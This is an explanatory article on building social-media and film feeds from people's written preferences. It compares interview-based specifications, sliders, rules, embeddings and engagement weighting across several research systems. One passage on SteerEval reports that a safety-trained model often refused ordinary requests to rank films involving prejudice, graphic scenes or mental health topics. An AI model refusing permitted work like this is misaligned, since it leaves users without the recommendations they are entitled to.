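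The program then looks for the set of preference weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

misfit(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term measures how badly the weights explain the person's choices, and the second discourages extreme weights. The third term grows as θ moves away from θ̄, the weights implied by the person's corrections, and μ determines how much those corrections count.

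Suppose someone chooses a sad historical film because they like the costumes. The choice alone could mean that they enjoy sadness, history or both. If they remove the statement about sadness, the program attributes more of the choice to history.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. The corrections could improve predictions of choices the program had not seen, and they consistently made people more willing to endorse the results. A feed interviewer could borrow the idea by showing each line of the specification beside a post it would admit or reject.

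### Overspecification

A specification can describe every preference accurately and still include so many conditions that too few posts meet them all. Suppose 400 of the available posts are about gardening, and half of them meet any given further condition. If the conditions are independent, about 25 posts meet all four of four conditions, and only 12 or 13 meet all five of five. Participants in the Stanford study saw 20 posts per feed, so with five conditions the system would have to fill the rest of each feed with posts that fail at least one.

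It may then choose the wrong compromise. One participant who wanted posts about *Star Wars* said that some posts in the interview feed seemed unrelated to it, and that the feed from their original description had more *Star Wars* content. If someone asks for *Star Wars* posts that are also thoughtful, friendly, detailed and free of spoilers, a post about another film might meet four of the five conditions and a blunt post about *Star Wars* only two, but a person would know at once to keep the *Star Wars* post.

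In the earlier study, eight participants complained about irrelevant posts in their interview feeds. For four of them, the system had scored the posts in the interview feed markedly lower than those in the original feed, which suggests that it had run out of suitable posts. For two others, the interview feed's scores were slightly lower.

Weak answers make this worse. A user who is asked to choose between practical tips and personal stories may pick tips to be polite, and the specification may then penalise stories. If the interview continues this way, the feed fills up with similar posts that match one narrow description. Participants who found their interview feeds repetitive described the original ones as broader and more balanced.

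Popowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this. Besides the importance ratings and the rules for the interviewer, they made the system's first check of each post's topic deliberately generous so that it would not discard promising posts too early. The interviewer cannot learn from any of these safeguards how many posts would remain if another condition were added. A few participants ended up with blank feeds.

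The most direct solution would be to let the interviewer count the posts that meet each new condition. If there were hardly any, it could tell the user and offer a looser condition. Popowski and colleagues recommend this kind of feedback, along with a way for users to mark an answer as tentative. They also suggest searching a larger collection of posts, which would help people who really do have narrow preferences.

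How the system handles subjects the interview did not cover also matters. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, the model that writes the personalised answer is instructed to use only the preferences a person has stated, and "neutral defaults" for everything else. A feed specification could include the same instruction, so that a person who never mentioned humour gets the default amount of it.

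### Text compared with other forms of specification

*Who doesn't like dinosaurs?* (Schnabel, Ramos and Amershi, 2020) describes a trade-off between the time and effort a method requires from users and the richness of the information it provides. A slider takes a second to move but conveys only one number.

| Form | What the user does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Sets how much of a given quality to allow, such as rudeness | Very quick to change | The user can't redefine the quality or add a new one |
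| Rule builder | Combines keywords, topics or authors | The user can see exactly why a post was removed | It misses wording that the user did not foresee |
| Ratings | Scores items, for example out of ten | Each rating takes little thought | A score doesn't include the reason for it |
| Example labels | Marks posts to keep or remove | It works for people who can't define what they dislike | It takes many labels, and the system may learn the wrong pattern |
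| Text | Describes the feed in ordinary words | It can express purposes, exceptions and new ideas | It is hard to refine, and the model may misread it |

A slider fails when people disagree about what it controls. As Wang and colleagues point out, many moderation tools offer a fixed list of concepts, such as racism or misogyny, and let users adjust only the sensitivity. Someone whose idea of misogyny differs from the platform's will get the wrong posts at every setting.

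Rules give people more control. In the rule builder that Wang and colleagues tested, a user could remove comments that contained an attacking phrase and mentioned politics, but make an exception for gun rights. The tool highlighted the phrases that had triggered each removal. The user still had to think of the phrases, though the tool suggested similar ones.

Popowski and colleagues chose text because a language model does the ranking. Sliders or blocks would have to be converted to text before the model could use them, and they would let users express only what the designers had provided for.

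In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, written instructions scored about 0.11 higher than rules and 0.14 higher than labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unwanted comments a filter catches with the share of its removals that are correct. But the methods did not reliably differ in the share of all comments they classified correctly. The instructions removed more comments overall, with a similar share of mistakes, so they also removed more that people wanted to keep, and someone who hates missing things might reasonably prefer rules.

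Written reviews add information to ratings. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight language models five of a person's past ratings and asked them to predict another. In a second condition, the models also saw the reviews the person had written. They were tested on three datasets, covering films, books and recipes. Adding the reviews improved the ordering of items in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and reduced the average size of the errors in 21. The biggest gain they highlight was a 13% reduction in errors for OpenAI's o3 on films. For books and recipes, however, predicting the person's average rating gave smaller errors than any of the models did, with or without reviews, because most people had given nearly everything top marks.

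Ryu and Yanaka also tried general descriptions of a person's taste, such as "I like action movies", and these helped less than reviews of particular items. Language models had written the descriptions by summarising the same reviews, so the result is evidence of what a summary can lose, but weaker evidence about descriptions that people write themselves. A specification that reduces a person's reactions to general rules has the same weakness. Including a few of the person's own comments about real posts might help.

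For *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), people wrote short paragraphs about the films they liked and disliked, and named five of each. As Arustashvili and Balog summarise the result, recommendations based on such descriptions can compete with those based on lists of items, particularly when the system knows little else about the person.

*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways of representing the same people's preferences: a table of which users had interacted with which items, free-form text about each user's preferences, and a table of named features that a language model produced from that text. The first is the usual basis for collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people liked.

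Predictions from text were substantially better than collaborative filtering for people with little history, and remained competitive as histories grew. The table of features kept most of the text's predictive value, and combining all three representations consistently gave the best predictions.

For feed interviews, the result for the table of features suggests that a system could collect preferences as text, because people find it natural to talk that way, and then store most of what matters as a short list of features that the user can check quickly. The news specification might become high values for US relevance and linked sources and a negative value for alarmism. The list would have little room for exceptions, so the system would still need the text for those.

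### Profiles written from a person's history

A language model can also write a profile without asking the person anything. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) sets out a method with two steps:

Pᵤ = LLM(Eᵤ)

ŷ = f(Pᵤ, Iᵢ)

Here Eᵤ is the set of reviews that user u has written, which a language model condenses into a profile Pᵤ. A second model, f, takes the profile and a description Iᵢ of an item and predicts ŷ, the rating the user would give the item.

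Traditional recommenders summarise a person's history as a list of numbers. According to *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), people can read a text profile and a different model can use it, while the numbers are closely tied to the model that produced them. A specification written from interview answers has the same two advantages.

Arustashvili and Balog made profiles of this kind for 1,000 researchers. They gave a language model the titles and abstracts of the earlier half of each person's papers and had it describe the person's interests, in about 117 words on average. Recommenders then used each profile to rank 1,000 other papers. The correct answers were works the person cited in later papers but had not cited before.

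The contents differ a good deal from those of the news specification. The published examples list fields and methods, such as rare particle decays or X-ray spectroscopy of black holes. They contain no exclusions and nothing about tone, difficulty or how to treat a paper that only partly fits. A publication record can't easily supply these details, because it shows what someone worked on but not whether they are still interested in it.

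The profiles also varied by model. GPT-4o tended to write either narrow or broad profiles, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote more in between. One profile combines the spectral theory of a mathematical operator with an experiment on neutrinos. It could describe one versatile physicist or mix the records of two people with the same name. The physicist would know immediately, which is a good reason to show people their profiles before using them.

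Still, people's own accounts of themselves are not always the better guide. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), 20 participants ranked AI-written replies to ten workplace situations. One reply used an AI-inferred profile of the participant's communication style, another used the participant's own description of themselves, and a third used no profile. Participants ranked the reply based on the inferred profile first 42.5% of the time, the one with no profile 32.5%, and the one based on their own description 25%.

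The study was small, and describing how you write to colleagues is very different from answering interview questions about a feed. People may misjudge how they write but still know which topics they don't want to read about, such as soccer.

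## Ranking items by the specification

Once GPT-5 has written the specification, the Stanford system looks for posts that fit it. A relevance filter first discards posts on unrelated subjects. GPT-5 then gives each remaining post a quality score from 0 to 1, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first. Popowski and colleagues ordered posts by this score alone, leaving out likes, the age of a post and whether the user knows its author.

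### The relevance filter and the quality score

To build the filter, GPT-5 reads the specification and writes a brief paragraph listing the broad topics that could be relevant, including related ones. It is instructed to leave out qualifications, so if the specification describes a feed of calm local news, the paragraph mentions local news but not calmness.

GPT-5 then compares posts with this paragraph, ten at a time. It gives a post 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. A partial match gets 0.5 if it leans towards relevance and 0.4 if it leans away, which presumably puts it just above or just below the cut-off. When the model reads ten posts together, one post might affect the score of the next, so Popowski and colleagues wrote the instructions like a short computer program that tells the model to hide all the posts, look at one, score it and clear its memory. A language model can't actually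 do this, but the scores agreed closely with those it gave to posts one at a time, and a plainer prompt did worse.

For the quality score, GPT-5 reads the whole specification and a single post, then replies with a number to one decimal place. That allows only 11 different scores, so many posts tie when there are a hundred or more to rank.

### Why one prompt was not enough

Popowski and colleagues found that when a single prompt covered both judgements, posts on topics the user had excluded could score highly because they met the other criteria. An excluded topic should rule out a post, but the model weighed it against the post's merits.

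The participant who wanted four sports, including baseball but not soccer, had also asked for scores, injury reports and historical facts. Consider two invented posts:

- "The Mariners have put their catcher on the injured list with a sore wrist."
- "Full time: Arsenal 2, Chelsea 1. Arsenal's captain limped off, but it's their first win there in six years."

The soccer post has a score, an injury and a historical fact, so a single prompt might well rank it above the baseball post. Suppose instead that the filter's paragraph lists the four sports, along with sports injuries and statistics. The baseball post gets 1 for relevance and moves on to the quality step, where it might score 0.8 as a breaking update on one of the right sports. The soccer post matches only partly, and if GPT-5 rates it as leaning away from relevance, it gets 0.4 and the system drops it before the quality step.

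If GPT-5 lets the soccer post through the filter, the model has to apply the exclusion at the quality step and score the post 0. The filter's paragraph is deliberately broad and lists no exclusions, so the filter is most reliable against posts on quite different subjects and can still let through an unwanted topic that is close to a wanted one.

### Bonsai

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, describe another system for making Bluesky feeds, which they presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human–computer interaction. Bonsai doesn't interview people. The user describes a feed, and the system turns the description into settings that the user can edit at any time, including after seeing the feed. It works in four steps:

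1. In planning, the language model GPT-4o suggests sources for the feed and writes short statements of what to include and what to limit. The sources can be accounts, hashtags, searches or feeds that other people have made.
2. In sourcing, Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days. It then looks for new posts every half hour.
3. In curating, GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10. Posts the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, preferred ones 5 to 7, posts that match no preference 3 or 4, and those to show less often 1 or 2. Bonsai removes anything that scores 0.
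4. In ranking, Bonsai combines this relevance score with how recent and how popular each post is.

The last step uses a weighted Borda count, a method that combines several rankings by adding up positions:

s(p) = w₁ × relevance rank + w₂ × recency rank + w₃ × popularity rank

The post with the lowest total comes first. The user sets the weights by choosing one of four styles: Focused, Fresh, Balanced or Trending. The table shows three invented posts under equal weights, as in the Balanced style, and under weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which illustrate a style that favours relevance.

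| Post | Relevance rank | Recency rank | Popularity rank | Total, equal weights | Total, relevance favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.9 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.7 |

Post A best matches what the user asked for but comes last under equal weights. A Borda count also ignores the size of the gaps between posts, so a post loses one place whether it is slightly or much less relevant than the one above. Popularity brings some engagement back into the ranking, although it is other people's engagement and the user decides how much it counts.

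### What Bonsai's users found

Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for 6 to 25 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. El Malki and colleagues interviewed the users before and after the trial. Seven annotators also compared posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds with the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% to be posts that Bonsai should have excluded.

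Participants used their feeds to discover some content and avoid other content. One wanted to read researchers' posts about their work but not their posts about politics, and Bonsai separated the two. Another was relieved that they could like or reply to a post without worrying about how it would affect the feed.

Starting was easy. A participant with a lot of experience of other feed-building tools said that Bonsai took five minutes to produce something that would otherwise have taken hours. Opinions on further work were divided:

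- Four participants put considerable effort into improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile. One spent five more minutes adding particular accounts and said that it sharpened the feed "dramatically".
- Five made few changes because the first version was good enough.
- Six were disappointed with their first feed, and either stopped using it or built a different one.

People who had built feeds before were more willing to put in effort. Those used to ordinary feeds expected to do almost nothing, and one wanted more control but also wanted to "continue to be lazy". Participants also struggled to tell which source a post came from, which made it hard to know what to edit.

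Some wishes were uncomfortable to write down, a step that learning from clicks doesn't require. One person wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when other people had to live through it.

The study had no comparison feed. People who volunteer to build feeds probably mind the work less than most, so the general public would likely report more effort than the participants did.

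### The cost of reading every post

Each Stanford feed starts with 10,000 stored posts. The relevance filter alone requires 1,000 requests to GPT-5, and each post that passes requires one more. The process takes up to five minutes, most of it spent on filtering.

*Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts* (2026) collected 17.8 million public posts in one week, or about 2.5 million a day. At five minutes for every 10,000 posts, filtering one day's posts for one person would take about 21 hours. Running more requests at once would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. Each additional person's specification would require filtering all the posts again.

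Bonsai reads much less because it looks only at the sources in the user's settings. With 20 sources, it would start with at most 2,000 posts. Even so, El Malki and colleagues doubt that a large platform would adopt their design unless it made far fewer calls to a language model.

Both teams suggest using embeddings for the early steps. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A service can compute each post's embedding once and reuse it for any number of users' requests, since each comparison takes little computation. It can also train a small, fast model to imitate the language model's judgements.

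Meta already uses a design that needs less computation on Instagram and Facebook. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows people a list of their interests in plain words and lets them add or remove entries. If someone adds "painting", the system searches for matching videos by keyword and by embedding. It also looks for videos similar to any relevant ones the person has watched or liked. A small model then checks whether each candidate is on topic.

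Guo and colleagues tested how much each part helped by switching them off one after another, without restoring any, for randomly chosen groups of Instagram users. They measured the share of newly added interests for which a person received at least one matching video later the same day. Removing the extra ranking points for new interests lowered this share by 8.7 percentage points. Removing the places reserved near the top of the feed lowered it by another 11.1 points, and removing the dedicated searches lowered it by another 13.7. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, but the results support the argument by Carroll and colleagues that reordering an existing feed is not enough. However, an interest like "painting" is much simpler than a Stanford specification and doesn't cover tone or exceptions.

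### Too few matching posts

The Stanford system searches 10,000 posts, then another 10,000 if the first batch contains fewer than 100 that might be relevant. It has no more to search after those 20,000, which are less than 1% of what Bluesky users publish in a day. If one post in 5,000 is about a particular hobby, the system will find about four of them, although a full day's posts would include around 500. Some of the trouble that looks like overspecification therefore comes from searching too few posts. The system could search more if the first step took less computation.

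Bonsai handles shortages differently. It instructs GPT-4o to include posts that match no preference, as long as they don't match an exclusion, to add variety. This makes the feed less likely to run out, but someone who asked for a narrow feed may also get general posts. This may explain some of the posts that the annotators judged not relevant.

### Balance and variety across a feed

Scoring posts one at a time can't produce a balanced feed. Suppose someone wants half jokes and half news, and the jokes score 0.9 while the news scores 0.7. The top 20 posts will all be jokes. Changing the specification doesn't solve this, because the right score for the eleventh joke depends on the ten before it, and the model scores each post separately from the others.

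*Chat with the 'For You' Algorithm* (Niu, Vishnuvardhan and Punnam, 2025) reports a similar problem with TKGPT, a chatbot that lets people steer a feed of TikTok videos. TKGPT turns requests into weighted keywords. In the pilot version, a language model rated hashtags, and each video's priority was the sum of its hashtags' ratings. If #basketball was rated 2 and #LA was rated 1, a video with both had a priority of 3. Seven of the 14 participants complained of repetition. One asked for more fashion and then saw nothing else for the rest of the session, even after asking for more variety.

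Niu and colleagues fixed this by giving each keyword a share of the next 32 videos. The most important keyword gets half of them, the second a quarter, the third about an eighth, and so on. TKGPT then shuffles the videos. When 50 new participants tried this version, their average rating for feeling in control was 1.42 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.00 in the pilot. The average rating for whether the videos had become more diverse rose from −0.86 to 0.36. The new version also searched TikTok for fresh videos, so the shares may not explain all of the improvement.

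Shares are easy to understand, but keywords miss much of what people mean. One participant asked for relaxing videos and got loud ones. Another wanted tips on training a dog and got some videos that only showed dogs in training. A language model that scores each video's description against a written request might be better at picking out the training tips, but it could still rate a loud video as relaxing.

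A more common remedy is to rerank the list after scoring. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the recommender makes a long list of relevant items and a second program picks a shorter list from it, one item at a time, balancing relevance against variety. A simple rule for choosing the next item i is to take the one with the highest value of

score(i) − λ × (similarity of i to the closest item already chosen)

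where λ sets how much variety matters. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the feed already has one joke. Another joke, with a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, gets 0.9 − 0.24, or 0.66. A news post with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.1 gets 0.67, so it goes next. The same stage can also make other adjustments, such as the boost for fresh items described in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System* (2025).

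CLEAR tracks variety over time by counting how much content a person has recently seen that matches each interest they have added. These counts fade as time passes. The system promotes an interest less when its count is high and looks for more matching content when its count is low. This prevents a newly added interest from flooding the feed.

Reranking adds variety but doesn't produce a particular mix. Someone who wants a third of their feed to be local news needs a quota like TKGPT's. The specification would have to state that quota separately from the description of a good post. An interviewer would also need to ask about it, which the Stanford interviewer's instructions currently forbid.

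### Whether an edit changes the ranking

A written specification gives people control only if editing it changes the ranking. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) tested this with films. A language model wrote a profile of each user's taste from 50 films they had rated. Zhou and colleagues then added a request to see more or less of something, and compared the rankings of 100 films before and after. The requests covered 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as a dog dying, with ten users for each.

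Half of the 100 films had feature t. The measure, AUCₜ, is the probability that a randomly chosen film with the feature ranks above a randomly chosen film without it. It is 1 if all the films with the feature come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. The change after an edit, ΔAUCₜ, should be positive when the user asks for more of the feature and negative when they ask for less.

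| How the system ranked the films | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model scored each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
| Same, genres only | +0.110 | −0.065 |
| Same, content warnings only | +0.032 | −0.017 |
| Same, with the whole profile rewritten to fit the request | +0.059 | −0.038 |
| Same, with each film's description stating whether it had the feature | +0.130 | −0.168 |
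| Similarity of embeddings | +0.064 | +0.047 |

When a language model scored the films, asking for more of a feature moved the ranking in the right direction on average for 89 of the 94 features, and asking for less did so for 76. But the changes were small. If a film with ghosts in it had an even chance of ranking above one without, asking for more ghosts would raise that chance to only about 55%. Asking not to see films in which the dog dies made almost no difference (−0.001).

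The main reason seems to be that the model lacked information about which films had the feature. It had only a title and a short description, which rarely includes plot details such as what happens to the dog. When Zhou and colleagues added the information, requests for less of a feature became about six times as effective. Missing information should be less of a problem for text posts, because the model gets the whole post. The Stanford system also uses GPT-5, while Zhou and colleagues used a much smaller and older model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For both reasons, their figures probably underestimate how well a feed would respond.

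Safety training caused another problem. Zhou and colleagues started with 128 content warnings but set aside 53 because the model often refused or badly misread requests, especially when asked for more films involving prejudice, graphic scenes or certain mental health topics.

For feeds, the most important result is the one for embeddings, since they are the obvious way to reduce costs. Asking for less of something moved it up the ranking. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, brings the profile closer to items about that topic. A feed that used embeddings to compare posts with "no politics" could therefore fill up with politics. It would be safer to use embeddings only to find posts on the topics a person wants, and to use a language model for the exclusions. The Stanford filter's paragraph would suit the embedding search because it lists only topics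 to include.

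## Balancing stated wishes against predicted behaviour

The Stanford system ranks posts only by how well they fit the specification, so anything the user didn't mention doesn't affect the ranking, even a taste that is obvious from their past behaviour. An engagement ranking, on the other hand, can ignore what the user has plainly asked for. Designs for large services usually combine the two approaches, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

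### What each kind of evidence misses

A nine-question interview can't establish that someone enjoys one cartoonist and is tired of another. A recommender can learn thousands of small preferences like this from behaviour, without any effort from the user.

But behaviour is often ambiguous. Someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may be interested in the awards, the artist or the dress (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, 2024). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a survey that asked people how well the videos they had just watched matched their interests. When the company's earlier rules for inferring interests identified a video as a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time.

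More data can reduce this sort of ambiguity. It doesn't help when people consistently click on things they would rather not see.

### A model of inconsistent preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly the whole bowl without thinking. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might well have wanted more, but the host can't distinguish the two cases by how much the guest ate.

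Their model divides a person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead and cares about the visit as a whole. Four numbers describe how a visit goes:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as it still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done in the time one item takes.
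- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person moves on to the next item without deciding to.

If an item doesn't appeal to system 1, system 2 decides whether to continue, and it leaves if it has had enough. Once system 2 has had enough, the person stays only as long as each item appeals to system 1, and these extra items take up time and bring no value. On average, 1/(1 − q) items bring value and another p/(1 − p) bring none. So the net value of a visit is

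v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

The table uses invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the feed | p | q | Items that bring value | Items consumed | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| More worthwhile | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| More compulsive | 5/6 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Extremely compulsive | 15/16 | 0.8 | 5 | 20 | −5 |

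The more worthwhile feed and the more compulsive one both double the length of a visit, from five items to ten, but the first doubles the value of the visit and the second halves it. They would look equally good in an A/B test that measured only length.

Nobody would actually spend 20 items' worth of time on the extremely compulsive feed. People also use system 2 to decide whether to open the app, and they stay away because they know what system 1 will do once they are inside. As a feed becomes more compulsive, visits therefore get longer until the person suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

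The model assumes that the platform wants people to be happy. The harm comes from treating behaviour as preference, so even a platform with no interest in profit could cause it. Removing everything that appeals to system 1 would not help, because system 2 may like some of it too. The platform has to find out which of its content is like crisps, which people keep eating without valuing them, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of extra data could help. An interview could provide some, since a person may be able to say that celebrity quarrels keep them scrolling and that they always regret it.

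One objection is that the model simply defines system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. Someone who asks for only documentaries may be describing the viewer they would like to be, and an evening of silly videos may do them more good. The model also establishes that longer visits can go with less value, but finding out how often they do would require measurements of a real feed.

### Ranking tweets by what people said they wanted

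Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made such a comparison on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

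The engagement ranking showed angrier tweets than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. People wanted its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones (0.06), and they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking.

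Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

However, the feed based on stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. People's feelings about the two sides after reading didn't differ reliably between the two feeds. So a feed that follows stated preferences could be more pleasant to read and still expose people to fewer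 opposing views.

The narrow choice of tweets may have made this worse. Each feed took its ten tweets from only about 20, and the engagement ranking had chosen half of those. Participants might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. Milli and colleagues also cite research on Facebook that found the reverse for race and religion, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group.

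A small change to the method seems to avoid most of the drawback. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the original feed broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead put the less hostile tweet first, hostile content fell sharply and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. Because the rule applies only to ties, it never puts a tweet the person wanted less above one they wanted more.

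These were judgements of individual tweets, and an interview might produce different results. Someone who rejects every opposing tweet may still tell an interviewer they would like to read reasonable people they disagree with.

### Adding a request to the score

CTRL-Rec, the method of Carroll and colleagues, keeps the engagement ranking and adds the person's typed request to it as one more signal:

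score(u, i, r) = score_base(u, i) + w_control v(u, i, r)

Here score_base is the usual weighted sum of predicted behaviour and other signals, and r is the request. The function v estimates how satisfied user u would be with item i, given that request, and w_control sets how much this estimate counts.

A language model could estimate v, but reading every item again for each new request would be infeasible with a catalogue of billions. Carroll and colleagues therefore train two embedding models to approximate the language model's answer:

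v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The first model, f, turns the user and the request into a list of numbers, and the second, g, turns the item into a list of the same length. The dot means that the system multiplies each pair of matching numbers and adds up the results.

Real embeddings have many numbers with no simple meaning, but an example with two shows how the scoring works. Suppose the first number represents how funny a film is and the second how cruel it is. A request for witty films that aren't mean might become (1, −1). A gentle comedy at (0.8, 0.1) then scores 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7, while a cruel one at (0.9, 0.7) scores 0.2.

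The service can store g for every item in advance, so a new request needs only one embedding and some multiplication. The request can therefore affect which items the service retrieves, as well as their final order.

Carroll and colleagues trained the two models on films, in four steps:

1. Claude 3.5 wrote a summary of each film in MovieLens, a public dataset with about 87,000 films and 32 million ratings.
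2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote requests that people in the dataset might plausibly make. There were ten categories, which included passing moods, lasting preferences, hopes for self-improvement and filters with several logical conditions.
3. Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters, scored how well randomly chosen films matched each request.
4. The researchers trained f and g to reproduce these scores, of which there were 220,000.

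All 220,000 judgements are therefore simulated. If Llama's judgements of what makes a film cosy differ from most people's, f and g will learn Llama's.

The training may help with exclusions, which ordinary comparisons of embeddings handle badly. When Carroll and colleagues asked for films with the feel of *Her* but not about AI, the system gave good suggestions, including *Garden State*, *Once* and *Lars and the Real Girl*, though this is only one example.

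### Why CTRL-Rec mixes ranks

Carroll and colleagues ranked all the films by predicted engagement, ranked them again by fit with the request, and combined each film's two positions. In their tests, this worked better than adding the two raw scores.

They suspect the reason is how the scores are spread out. Both lie between 0 and 1, but one may vary over far more of that range than the other. Suppose nearly all films have a predicted engagement between 0.01 and 0.05, while their match with a request varies from 0.1 to 0.9. If the system weights the two scores equally, the match almost entirely determines the combined score. Ranks don't have this problem because both lists run from first place to last. But, as with Bonsai's Borda count, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores.

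### The study of Letterboxd users

Carroll and colleagues first tried the method on simulated users. They randomly paired MovieLens users and had Gemini try to make one user's recommendations resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap, and typed requests closed about 30% to 45% of what remained, with larger gains for pairs whose tastes differed more. However, Gemini had access to the target list, and real people have no such list to describe.

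Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, then looked for films to watch. Each spent eight minutes with the filters alone and eight with the filters and typed requests, in varying order. The recommendations drew on their own Letterboxd ratings.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and typed requests | Statistically reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
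| Ease of expressing preferences (1 to 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Recommended films the person liked | 14% | 16% | No |
| Recommended films the person had already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |

People felt more in control and more satisfied, and they liked no fewer of the films, but with 19 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate change in likes. The recommendations also included fewer films they had already seen, which is useful in practice because a ranking that learns from someone's history tends to suggest films from that history.

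The researchers set w_control to 0.995. They describe the method as interpolation, which normally means that the two weights add up to 1, so engagement would have had a weight of only 0.005. Even that small weight can matter with 87,000 films to rank, because a lead of 20,000 places in the engagement ranking would be worth about as much as a lead of 100 places in the match ranking. Engagement would then have mattered mostly for choosing among films that already fitted the request well.

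The study used the same weight for every participant, so it can't show whether another balance would have pleased people more. The participants were also film enthusiasts choosing something to watch, so the results may not apply to a feed, which has to remain good for weeks.

One participant began with a detailed request, then reconsidered: "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want." She decided to leave her preferences vague. A recommender that gave slightly less weight to stated requests might suit someone like her better.

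### How the weight changes the order

Suppose someone has told an interviewer that they want calm local news, and three posts are available. Post A is a furious argument about a national politician, post B is a lively dispute over a local bus route, and post C is a plain report on road repairs. The system combines predicted engagement with the match to the specification:

score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × match

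| Post | Engagement | Match | Score when w = 0 | Score when w = 0.5 | Score when w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **1.00** | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.69 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.92** |

With no weight on the match, the argument ranks first. With equal weights, the bus dispute ranks first, and with a weight of 0.9 on the match, the report on road repairs does. The bus dispute leads only when w is between about 0.44 and 0.57, so a platform that wants this kind of compromise has to choose the weight fairly carefully.

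The weight also means little without the formula. If the system adds w times the match to an unchanged engagement score, as in the CTRL-Rec equation, the same changes happen at weights of 0.8 and 1.33, so the argument would still be first at 0.5.

Mixing ranks gives another result. Post A is first for engagement and last for match, C is the reverse, and B is second for both. With equal weights all three tie, and no weight puts B ahead of both the others, because ranking discards how well B scores on each measure, which is reasonably well. This matters less with thousands of items, since a good compromise can be near the top of both lists.

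A weighted sum is also a poor way to enforce an exclusion. If w is 0.3, a post with an engagement score of 1.0 and a match of 0 scores 0.70, more than the bus dispute's 0.63, even though it might be about a subject the person has banned. Carroll and colleagues mention filtering out items below a threshold or multiplying the scores instead. Multiplication gives the banned post 0, A and C 0.20 each, and B 0.42. For a feed interview, the simplest approach would be to remove whatever the person has excluded and apply the weights only to what remains.

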